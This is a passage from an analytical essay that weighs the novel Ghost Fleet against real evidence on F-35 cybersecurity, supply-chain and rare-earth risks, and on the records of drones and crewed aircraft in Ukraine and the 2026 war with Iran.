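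In its 2026 assessment, GAO also gave a reason to doubt that old aircraft are safe from hackers. The Air Force is fitting the B-52, a 1950s design, with new engines, cockpit displays and a modern radar. The engine and radar programs each plan to run two key cybersecurity tests only after production begins, although Pentagon guidance recommended running them during development, when problems are easier to fix. Officials on the engine program say extensive laboratory testing will reduce the technical risk before then. Modernizing an old aircraft makes it less simple than the ones in the novel, and the Air Force plans to fly the B-52 through the 2050s.

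### Foreign materials, flaws and backdoors

The F-35 has had a real problem with a Chinese component, but it was very different from the one in the novel. On August 31, 2022, the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s because a magnet in a Honeywell machine contained a samarium-cobalt alloy from China. The machine supplies power for starting the engine and for ground maintenance. US law restricts the use of such metals from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia in weapons. Asiatopro's *F-35戦闘機に使われるレアアースは約417kg* (2026), a Japanese article that draws on defense press reports, traces the alloy to a supplier five tiers below Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer. Deliveries stopped for more than a month.

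The Pentagon stopped deliveries for legal reasons, not because of safety or performance concerns. A magnet has no circuitry, so nobody could have used it to take control of the aircraft. But the episode makes one step of the novel's plot more believable. A Chinese alloy entered the F-35 five tiers down the supply chain without the knowledge of Lockheed, the main contractor, so a chip presumably could too.

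Counterfeit parts have entered American weapons in much the same way. In 2012, the Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts, and identified China as the main source. Counterfeiters typically take old chips from scrapped electronics and sell them as new. Such a chip is dangerous because it may fail at a bad moment, but the seller usually wants money and cannot control the chip after the sale.

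Proving that a backdoor exists takes much stronger evidence than either of these. Someone has to find the hidden function, show that it works and rule out an innocent explanation, such as a feature the manufacturer left in for testing. No one has publicly proven that an enemy planted a hardware backdoor in an American weapon. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since a good backdoor would be hard to find and the Pentagon would probably keep a discovery secret. Gilmore's and GAO's findings aren't evidence of a backdoor, because a weak password can let a hacker in even if nobody has tampered with the chips.

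China's most obvious leverage is that it can simply refuse to sell. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a 2026 briefing on rare earths (metals used in powerful magnets), puts China's share at roughly 60 percent of mining, more than 90 percent of refining and close to 90 percent of finished permanent magnets. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) reports that in October 2025 China restricted exports of products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. China promised to address American shortages when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A month later, it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, as Khalid (2026) reported in *China Strikes Back at the Pentagon's Rare Earth Bet*.

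The US government is trying to end the dependence by tightening its rules, which could make shortages worse in the meantime. Tang, Funk and Ngowi (2026) reported in *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* that the White House was telling contractors to speed up production while imposing stricter bans on Chinese components. Rare earths go into Tomahawk missiles, THAAD interceptors and F-35s. Phoenix Tailings, a Massachusetts company that extracts these metals from mining waste, has a $500 million Pentagon loan for a new plant that will take 14 to 18 months to build. According to the 2026 briefing, most new projects are expected to reach full scale only around 2035.

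A shortage like this would make it harder to replace aircraft and missiles after the first weeks of a war, but it wouldn't bring down an F-35 in flight. It therefore fits Singer's recent worry about thin stocks better than it fits his novel. The size of the shortage is also uncertain. Asiatopro traced the often-repeated figure of 920 pounds of rare earths per F-35 to a congressional estimate from around 2012, and the aircraft has changed since then.

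### The F-35's software upgrades

The F-35's best-documented software trouble so far has come from its upgrade program. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a set of new computer hardware and software needed for later improvements called Block 4. Delays to TR-3 led the Pentagon to stop accepting new jets until July 2024. After deliveries resumed, it withheld $5 million per aircraft until the upgraded jets could fly in combat (Losey 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*). Gen. James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, warned, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over" (Losey 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*).

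He was right. In June 2026, Lt. Gen. Gregory Masiello, who runs the F-35 program, told senators that modernization was years behind schedule and readiness was the lowest on record (Scanlon, 2026, *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system*). GAO had just found that only one in four F-35s was fully mission capable, meaning able to perform all its assigned missions. Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* reported that Lockheed had delivered six jets without radars because a new model was late. The program made some progress that month, when a Navy maintenance center finished converting its first older F-35Bs to TR-3 (Satam, 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*).

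These delays support Singer's complaint about overly ambitious programs, but they aren't evidence that an enemy could hack the aircraft. Masiello also blamed a fleet that has outgrown its support system, which is partly a maintenance and logistics problem. The delays relate to security indirectly, because a program that takes years to deliver planned software may also be slow to fix a known vulnerability.

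### Whether drones escape the problem

Drones have the same kinds of weaknesses, and some of them are worse. A pilot who loses GPS and radio contact can still look out of the window, while a remotely piloted drone that loses its link depends on what its software can do alone. Small drones also use electric motors with rare-earth magnets, and China dominates the market for their parts. In October 2024, Chinese sanctions cut Skydio, the American drone maker that Singer advises, off from its main battery supplier, and the company had to ration batteries to its customers. Replacing F-35s with drones would therefore not end American dependence on China, and could increase it.

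Drones don't necessarily do badly in cyber tests, however. Gilmore listed two, the Reaper and the Shadow, among the 15 programs that completed their 2014 operational tests without a problem serious enough to lower his assessment. The list also included the F/A-18 fighter and the Apache helicopter, so it gives no reason to think that having a crew makes much difference.

The better case for drones is that a military can accept losing them and can replace the design more often. The Pentagon plans to fly the F-35 into the 2080s, so a flaw could remain in the fleet for decades, while a flaw in a cheap drone might disappear with the next model. Drones have this advantage only if the military buys several designs with different parts, because ten thousand drones that share one chip could fail together, as the F-35s do in the novel.

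### How likely is the whole story?

Eric Murphy, a mathematician and strategist for the US Air Force, made the most serious objection to the novel in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Ghost Fleet*. He granted that each Chinese success and each American mistake might be fairly likely, but the plot depends on all of them happening, which he compared to forecasting that a coin will keep landing on heads. He thought the endnotes made this problem worse because they increase readers' confidence in the story without making it more probable.

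Suppose the story depends on five steps: China gets its chips into American aircraft, nobody finds them, they work on command, the attack on satellites succeeds, and the war never turns nuclear. If the steps are independent and each has a 70 percent chance, the chance of all five happening is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. At 20 percent per step, the chance would be about 0.03 percent.

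The steps probably aren't independent, though. China would be more likely to attack satellites if it knew that its chips worked, and a Pentagon careless about one kind of security would probably be careless about others. If the first step has a 70 percent chance and each later one has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all of them succeed rises to about 46 percent. But success at one step can make another less likely. In the novel, China destroys American nuclear-armed submarines and seizes an American state, which would surely raise the risk of a nuclear response. Murphy complained that the authors had assumed this problem away "with a wave of the hand".

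Murphy's objection also matters more for some decisions than for others. The Navy should fix a satellite network that lets intruders in whether or not China could ever occupy Hawaii, because the repair is cheap and the flaw is dangerous on its own. Replacing a fleet of fighters is a much bigger decision, and anyone who uses the novel to argue for it needs the whole chain to be reasonably likely.

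Singer told the senators that he did not think a war like the one in *Ghost Fleet* was inevitable, and that he hoped to keep it in "the realm of fiction". Murphy had anticipated the defense that the book was only fiction, and answered that interviews with Singer and his co-author suggested they saw its future as possible or even probable. Singer and Murphy can both be right, since a war can be likely without being inevitable. Singer later returned to the real threat in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of P.W. Singer* (2017), for a House Armed Services Committee hearing on cyber warfare.

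Reviewing *Ghost Fleet* for Air University Press, Maj. Brent Ziarnick gave a "qualified 'yes'" to whether the novel teaches readers about modern warfare. He praised its treatment of technology and of American weakness in space, but found its reasons for the war mechanical. He also compared it to Hector Bywater's 1925 novel *The Great Pacific War*, which accurately described much of the later war with Japan. One successful novel doesn't show how often such novels are right, however, and readers have mostly forgotten the ones that were wrong.

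Brad Edmonson, a former Air Force officer, disliked the novel's treatment of the F-35 but drew a lesson from it that the aircraft's supporters might welcome. In Leading Edge's *Ghost Fleet and Airpower*, he wrote that Singer and Cole had to remove American airpower before China could win, and that the Directorate starts to lose once that airpower returns. He added that both sides lose large numbers of advanced fighters, so victory goes to whoever still has aircraft left. The plot isn't evidence for this, since Singer and Cole chose the winner, but Edmonson also cited a 2009 RAND study which found that the United States might have too few aircraft for a war with China. That shortage could be a reason to buy more F-35s, or to buy cheap drones, which could be fielded in far greater numbers.

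## How manned platforms and drones have fared in combat

In 2015 Singer told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon specialized in buying "the Pontiac Azteks of war". Pontiac designed the Aztek to be a sports car, a minivan and an SUV, and it was overengineered and overpriced. Singer thought the Pentagon had made the same mistake with several weapons by assuming that one design could handle every kind of war.

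Singer gave three examples without naming the models: jet fighters with less range than their World War II equivalents, a refueling tanker with no defenses against anything above a "medium threat", and a warship that the Navy's tester did not expect to survive intense combat. The fighters presumably include the F-35. The Air Force was then buying the KC-46 tanker, and the article he cited on the warship is about the Littoral Combat Ship.

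### What became of the three Azteks

Range is still a problem for American fighters, and even people who want more F-35s admit it. One of them is Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British think tank RUSI. His Foreign Affairs essay *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) puts the combat radius of current American fighters at roughly 350 to 600 miles. Combat radius is how far an aircraft can fly, fight and still get home. Guam is about 1,700 miles from Taiwan, so a fighter based there would have to refuel in the air, from tankers flying dangerously close to Chinese missiles and fighters.

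Singer warned that an enemy with longer reach could attack both the tankers and their bases. In the 2026 war with Iran, the bases were the bigger weakness. An Iranian attack damaged five tankers on the ground in Saudi Arabia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Better defensive equipment on the aircraft would not have helped while they were parked. All the tankers listed as losses were older KC-135s, so the war has not shown how well a KC-46 would survive an attack.

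In December 2025 the USS *Santa Barbara*, a Littoral Combat Ship, launched a LUCAS attack drone in the Arabian Gulf, the first such launch from a Navy ship, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea*. Singer had urged the senators to rethink what existing platforms were for, and suggested that submarines could carry unmanned systems much as aircraft carriers carry planes. The launch is a modest example of a new use for an existing ship, but it took place in an exercise and doesn't make the ship any harder to sink.

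### The F-35 in combat

The F-35 has done reasonably well in combat, although it has not yet faced an opponent as strong as China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026) describes Israel's 12-day air offensive against Iran, which began on June 13, 2025. Israel flew its own version of the F-35, but the campaign is hard to use as a test of the jet because Israel also sent older F-15s and F-16s.

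On March 4, 2026, an Israeli F-35 shot down an Iranian Yak-130 over Tehran, the first time an F-35 had shot down a crewed aircraft (Jennings, *Israeli F-35 claims type's first combat kill against manned aircraft*, 2026). The Yak-130 is a light combat jet also used as a trainer, so the shootdown is weak evidence of how an F-35 would do against a modern Chinese fighter.

Two weeks later, Iranian ground fire damaged an American F-35A stealth fighter, which landed safely. US officials at first mentioned only an emergency landing. In September the Pentagon's inspector general attributed the damage to "enemy fire", according to the Taiwanese news report *五角大廈證實美軍 F-35 匿蹤戰機在伊朗上空遭敵火受損* (林, 2026).

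By October 5, the United States had lost four F-15Es and no F-35s. This is only mild evidence for the F-35, because friendly fire destroyed three of the F-15Es, and the public record doesn't show how many missions each type flew or how dangerous they were.

### What Ukraine shows about drones

A year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Singer called the debate over whether drones mattered in conventional war "now over". In Defense One's *One Year In* (2023), he wrote that drones had been crucial in stopping Russian tank columns, more by finding targets for artillery than by firing their own missiles, and that they had helped sink the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. He was struck that thousands of small, cheap and often civilian drones were doing this work alongside large military ones.

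Singer suggested that historians might see Ukraine as they see the Spanish Civil War, where Germany tried out methods it later used in the blitzkrieg. In a more cautious reading published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Spain gave observers only glimpses of the next war, because both sides were far weaker than any great power and had only small numbers of early weapons.

Drone use has grown greatly since Singer wrote. T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the National Defense University, reported that Russia and Ukraine each planned to build more than four million drones in 2025. He also described a zone about 15 kilometers deep where troops can't move without coming under attack, in *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* (2025), a paper for the Stimson Center. Bronk wrote that small drones cause up to 70 percent of casualties in some parts of the front. Ukrainian commanders credited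 strike drones with 60 to 70 percent of all hits on Russian targets, according to Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran* (2026). Hits and casualties are different measures, and the commanders' figure is their own estimate, but by either measure drones play a major part in the war.

Cheap drones can also lower the cost of defense, which Singer has complained about. Military Times reported that Ukrainian interceptor drones, some costing as little as $1,000, succeeded 70 percent of the time against Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones in February 2026. If each attempt uses up one $1,000 interceptor, shooting down a Shahed costs about $1,400 on average, compared with more than $1 million for firing a single missile.

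Neither army has given up its older weapons, though. Hammes noted that both were still firing hundreds of thousands of artillery rounds. Crewed aircraft also still matter a great deal. Bronk argued that Ukraine's worst problem in holding key positions in 2024 and 2025 was the glide bomb, an unpowered bomb with wings that a crewed Russian Su-34 can release from more than 40 miles behind the front. These bombs weigh 500 to 3,000 kilograms and can destroy deep, hardened positions that small drones can't.

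### The rise and fall of the Bayraktar TB2

The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish surveillance and strike drone, was one of Ukraine's most powerful weapons in the first months of the war. By mid-2023 it rarely carried out strikes at the front, according to Averre in *The Future of Warfare Belongs to Old Drones With New Tricks*. Russia had improved its air defenses and jamming, and smaller, cheaper drones had taken over much of the work.

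The manufacturer, Baykar, has since turned the TB2 into a mother ship that carries 16 single-use drones and relays their signals. It can release them from a safer distance, and operators far behind the front can guide them. It isn't clear whether this will keep the TB2 useful, because the aircraft still has to stay close enough to relay the signals, and Russia can adapt again.

The TB2 went from celebrated to nearly irrelevant in little more than a year, a much faster decline than that of the crewed platforms Singer calls outdated. Its conversion resembles the Air Force's upgrades to the B-52, which kept the airframe and changed what it carries. An old platform, crewed or not, can stay useful if its owner can modify it quickly. But a former Marine maintenance commander told Averre that a cheap component can become expensive once the military has paid to integrate and test it.

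### Losses in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, is the best recent test of American aircraft. The Congressional Research Service counted 81 U.S. aircraft lost or damaged through October 5, of which 49 were drones and 32 had crews.

| What happened | Aircraft | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian strikes damaged them at their bases | Eight F-15s, five KC-135s, one A-10, one E-3 | 15 |
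| US forces destroyed them during a rescue in Iran | Four AH-6s, two MC-130Js | 6 |
| They were hit or damaged on combat or rescue flights | One each of F-15E, F-35A, A-10, HH-60W, AH-64 | 5 |
| Friendly fire destroyed them over Kuwait | Three F-15Es | 3 |
| Accidents and other incidents | Two KC-135s, one MH-60 | 3 |

By this count, Iran did three times as much damage to parked aircraft as to flying ones. The damage on the ground was often minor, and all eight F-15s returned to service. Still, Iran is a middle power, and China has many more missiles. The list leaves out an F-16 that crashed off Oman on December 4. US Central Command is still investigating the cause, though an American official told CBS that a missile had probably hit the plane, as Bickerton reported in *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (2026).

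Of the 49 drones lost, 45 were MQ-9 Reapers, which are large, slow and expensive. At the $33 million Singer quotes for a Predator, a drone of the same family, 45 would cost about $1.5 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated all American equipment losses through August 1 at $1.9 billion to $3.3 billion, so the Reapers probably account for a large share. Their losses support Singer's more recent complaint that the Pentagon's drones cost too much to lose. They don't show that drones are easier to shoot down than crewed aircraft, because commanders may have sent Reapers where they would not send a pilot. No crew died in the Reapers, whereas six people died in a single KC-135 crash.

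Cheap drones have a shorter combat record. American forces first used LUCAS, which costs about $35,000 per drone, in combat during the opening strikes, according to Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran* (2026). A student paper summarized in Air University's *Epic Fury* credits LUCAS with helping to suppress Iranian defenses, alongside cyber and space operations. If that is right, cheap drones made the sky safer for crewed aircraft. In June, an unmanned boat also picked up the crew of an Apache helicopter that an Iranian drone had apparently hit. The same type of boat rescued the F-16 pilot in December.

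The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) put the cost of the war at $33.4 billion by June 29, of which $22.3 billion was for munitions and only $3.7 billion for lost equipment. That $22.3 billion would have bought more than 600,000 LUCAS drones, though a LUCAS can't intercept a ballistic missile. Fortune's *The Pentagon admits that Iranian strikes damaged and destroyed hundreds of buildings* (2026) reported that the inspector general also found "strategic inventory shortfalls" and bottlenecks in replacing what US forces had fired.

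### Bronk's case against copying Ukraine

Bronk accepts that small drones have transformed infantry combat and that the US Army is behind. But he disputes that buying huge numbers of drones would help the United States much against China.

He thinks drones dominate in Ukraine because of conditions that would not exist in a Pacific war. The front is more than 600 miles long, with few troops on much of it. Neither side controls the air, both lost many of their best armored units early on, and artillery ammunition has run short. Cheap drones can therefore do a lot of damage within six to twelve miles of the front. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would have to cross thousands of miles of ocean, but even the longest-range drones guided by fiber-optic cable usually reach about 15 miles. Small drones also can't catch high-flying jets or stop ballistic missiles.

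Drones with more range and speed would cost more. Bronk expects the stealthy drones the Air Force wants to fly beside its fighters to cost as much as $20 million to $30 million each. He says even simple attack drones with enough range and performance for the Pacific would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and do much the same job as existing cruise missiles and decoys. He would rather spend the money on those missiles, F-35s, B-21 bombers, the planned F-47 fighter and attack submarines.

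He also points to China's purchases. China has the world's largest drone industry, yet it is on course to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. It also has about 60 modern radar aircraft that can direct a battle from the air, compared with 16 serviceable American ones. This is good evidence that China doesn't consider crewed aircraft obsolete, but China would be fighting close to its own bases, so short-range fighters suit it better than they suit the United States. Hammes cites a report that China has also ordered a million single-use attack drones.

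Bronk's argument is very strong against small quadcopters and weaker against long-range attack drones. But he says Taiwan could use hundreds of thousands of small drones against a landing force. That matters for Singer's argument because the United States could supply them before a war, so they wouldn't have to cross the Pacific under fire.

### Hammes's case against the current fleet

A month before Bronk's essay appeared, Hammes argued almost the opposite. He expects America's main platforms to fail in a war with China, and he doesn't think American industry could build enough of them even with unlimited money.

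Singer objects to the F-35 mainly because it spends most of its time on the ground. A 2024 Stimson study found that China could close American and Japanese air bases for up to a month at the start of a war, using only part of its missile force. Iran's strikes on parked aircraft make this worry more credible. Replacing the losses would also be slow. Lockheed Martin had built at most 13 F-35s a month at the time, and these were shared among 20 air forces, navies and marine forces. Building the planned 100 B-21 bombers would take 14 years at the projected rate of seven a year.

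Hammes would instead mass-produce missiles and drones that fit inside ordinary shipping containers. Trucks and merchant ships could carry the containers, and an enemy couldn't easily tell them from other cargo. Lockheed is testing a cruise missile projected to cost $150,000. At that price, the Pentagon could buy 22 of them for the cost of one JASSM-ER, a current long-range missile.

Hammes's argument is weakened by its reliance on weapons that, in many cases, are still company projections. He admits that some will disappoint and that they will cost more than estimated, and the Pentagon's Replicator program, which was meant to deliver cheap drones quickly, has already fallen badly behind schedule. He also makes an unfair comparison when he cites the F-35's lifetime cost of $855 million per aircraft. That sum would buy 5,700 missiles at $150,000 each, but an F-35 can fly many missions over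 several decades, while a missile flies once. The comparison depends on how long the F-35 survives, which is disputed.

Singer's evidence about ships is mixed too. He writes that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, arguably defeated the United States in the Red Sea. But by March 2025 they had targeted American warships more than 170 times without hitting one. The defense cost around $1 billion, which supports his point about money.

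Bronk and Hammes both think American fighters lack range and that the United States has far too few long-range missiles. They disagree about whether it should also buy more of the aircraft and ships that carry these missiles. Each says the other's force would arrive too late, and both may be right. In that case, the United States would fight a war in the next few years with roughly the platforms it has now, and the most useful purchase would be whatever munitions it can make fastest.

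### Why neither war settles the question

The evidence from Ukraine and Iran is harder to apply elsewhere because weapons perform differently in different places. A cheap drone works well against troops a few miles away, but it may not reach a ship a thousand miles out. Finding that ship may also require satellites or radar aircraft that cost far more than the drone.

A drone's effectiveness also depends on whether its payload is large enough for the target. China's Sunflower, a long-range drone similar to the Shahed, carries a 40-kilogram warhead. Hammes points out that even a small explosion among aircraft on a carrier's deck can put the ship out of action for weeks. The Sunflower's warhead would do little to a deeply buried bunker, which calls for something more like Russia's glide bombs.

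Air defenses and jamming vary just as much. The TB2 drone did well until Russia organized its air defenses. One Ukrainian regimental commander said in The Cipher Brief's *Ukraine is a Crucible of Innovation, Not a Perfect Blueprint* that Western drones fail as soon as they meet Russian jamming. One commander's complaint doesn't prove that every Western drone fails, but it is a good reason not to trust sales demonstrations. China's defenses would be much stronger than Iran's.

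### Learning faster than the enemy

In Breaking Defense's *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine’s drone war*, Kathleen McInnis and Ollie Shepers argue that the drones themselves are the wrong thing to copy, because Ukraine's real advantage is how quickly it improves them. Soldiers report problems directly to manufacturers, who can send back changes within days or weeks. McInnis and Shepers run a company that brings Ukrainian technology to American customers, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but the TB2's history supports it. So does a 2024 report by the think tank CNAS, which found that new drone ideas in Ukraine spread quickly to the enemy. This means that a new idea gives only a temporary advantage.

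In 2015, Singer called for exercises like the Army's Louisiana Maneuvers and the Navy's Fleet Problems before World War II, which helped discover new technology and talented officers, instead of exercises that confirm what the military already believes. In Ukraine, this kind of discovery happens faster and under harsher conditions because a real enemy is trying to defeat every change. In *Why some experts say the U.S. is in catch-up mode*, retired Army colonel Ken Gleiman told Rogin, Vela and Boulter that the United States faces the problem of building institutions that adapt this quickly without the pressure of a war.

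If they are right, buying millions of drones now and storing them would be a mistake. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister who now chairs a drone maker, told Averre that a drone is out of date within three to six months. Singer's objection to buying in bulk too early would apply to stockpiled drones too. Factories that can change designs quickly would be more useful than the stockpile.

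### A smaller crewed force with many drones

Many analysts favor a compromise in which fewer crewed aircraft and ships work with large numbers of cheaper unmanned systems. SLDinfo's *Lessons from the Drone Wars* calls this a move from "exquisite scarcity" to "intelligent mass". The crewed platforms would provide range, heavy weapons and human judgment, while the drones would scout, jam, act as decoys and face the greatest risks.

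Singer's view is closer to support for a mixed force of manned aircraft and drones than his talk of discarding the outdated suggests. In 2015 he imagined fighters with robotic wingmen, and long-range bombers taking over work from fighters, radar aircraft and drone controllers. The main difference is that Singer would give up old programs to pay for new ones, while a supporter of a mixed force could add drones and keep every F-35 on order.

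The Air Force's plan for about 1,000 autonomous wingmen shows how easily the compromise could go wrong. At Bronk's top estimate of $20 million to $30 million each, they would cost $20 billion to $30 billion in total, and he doubts that commanders could afford to lose them regularly. The drones would enlarge the fleet, but they would closely resemble the costly unmanned copies of crewed aircraft that Singer warned Congress about in 2023.

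The Air Force may end up with fewer crewed aircraft even if it doesn't intend to. It bought 48 F-35As in 2025 and plans to buy fewer in each remaining year of the decade, according to Bronk, while many of its other aircraft are wearing out.
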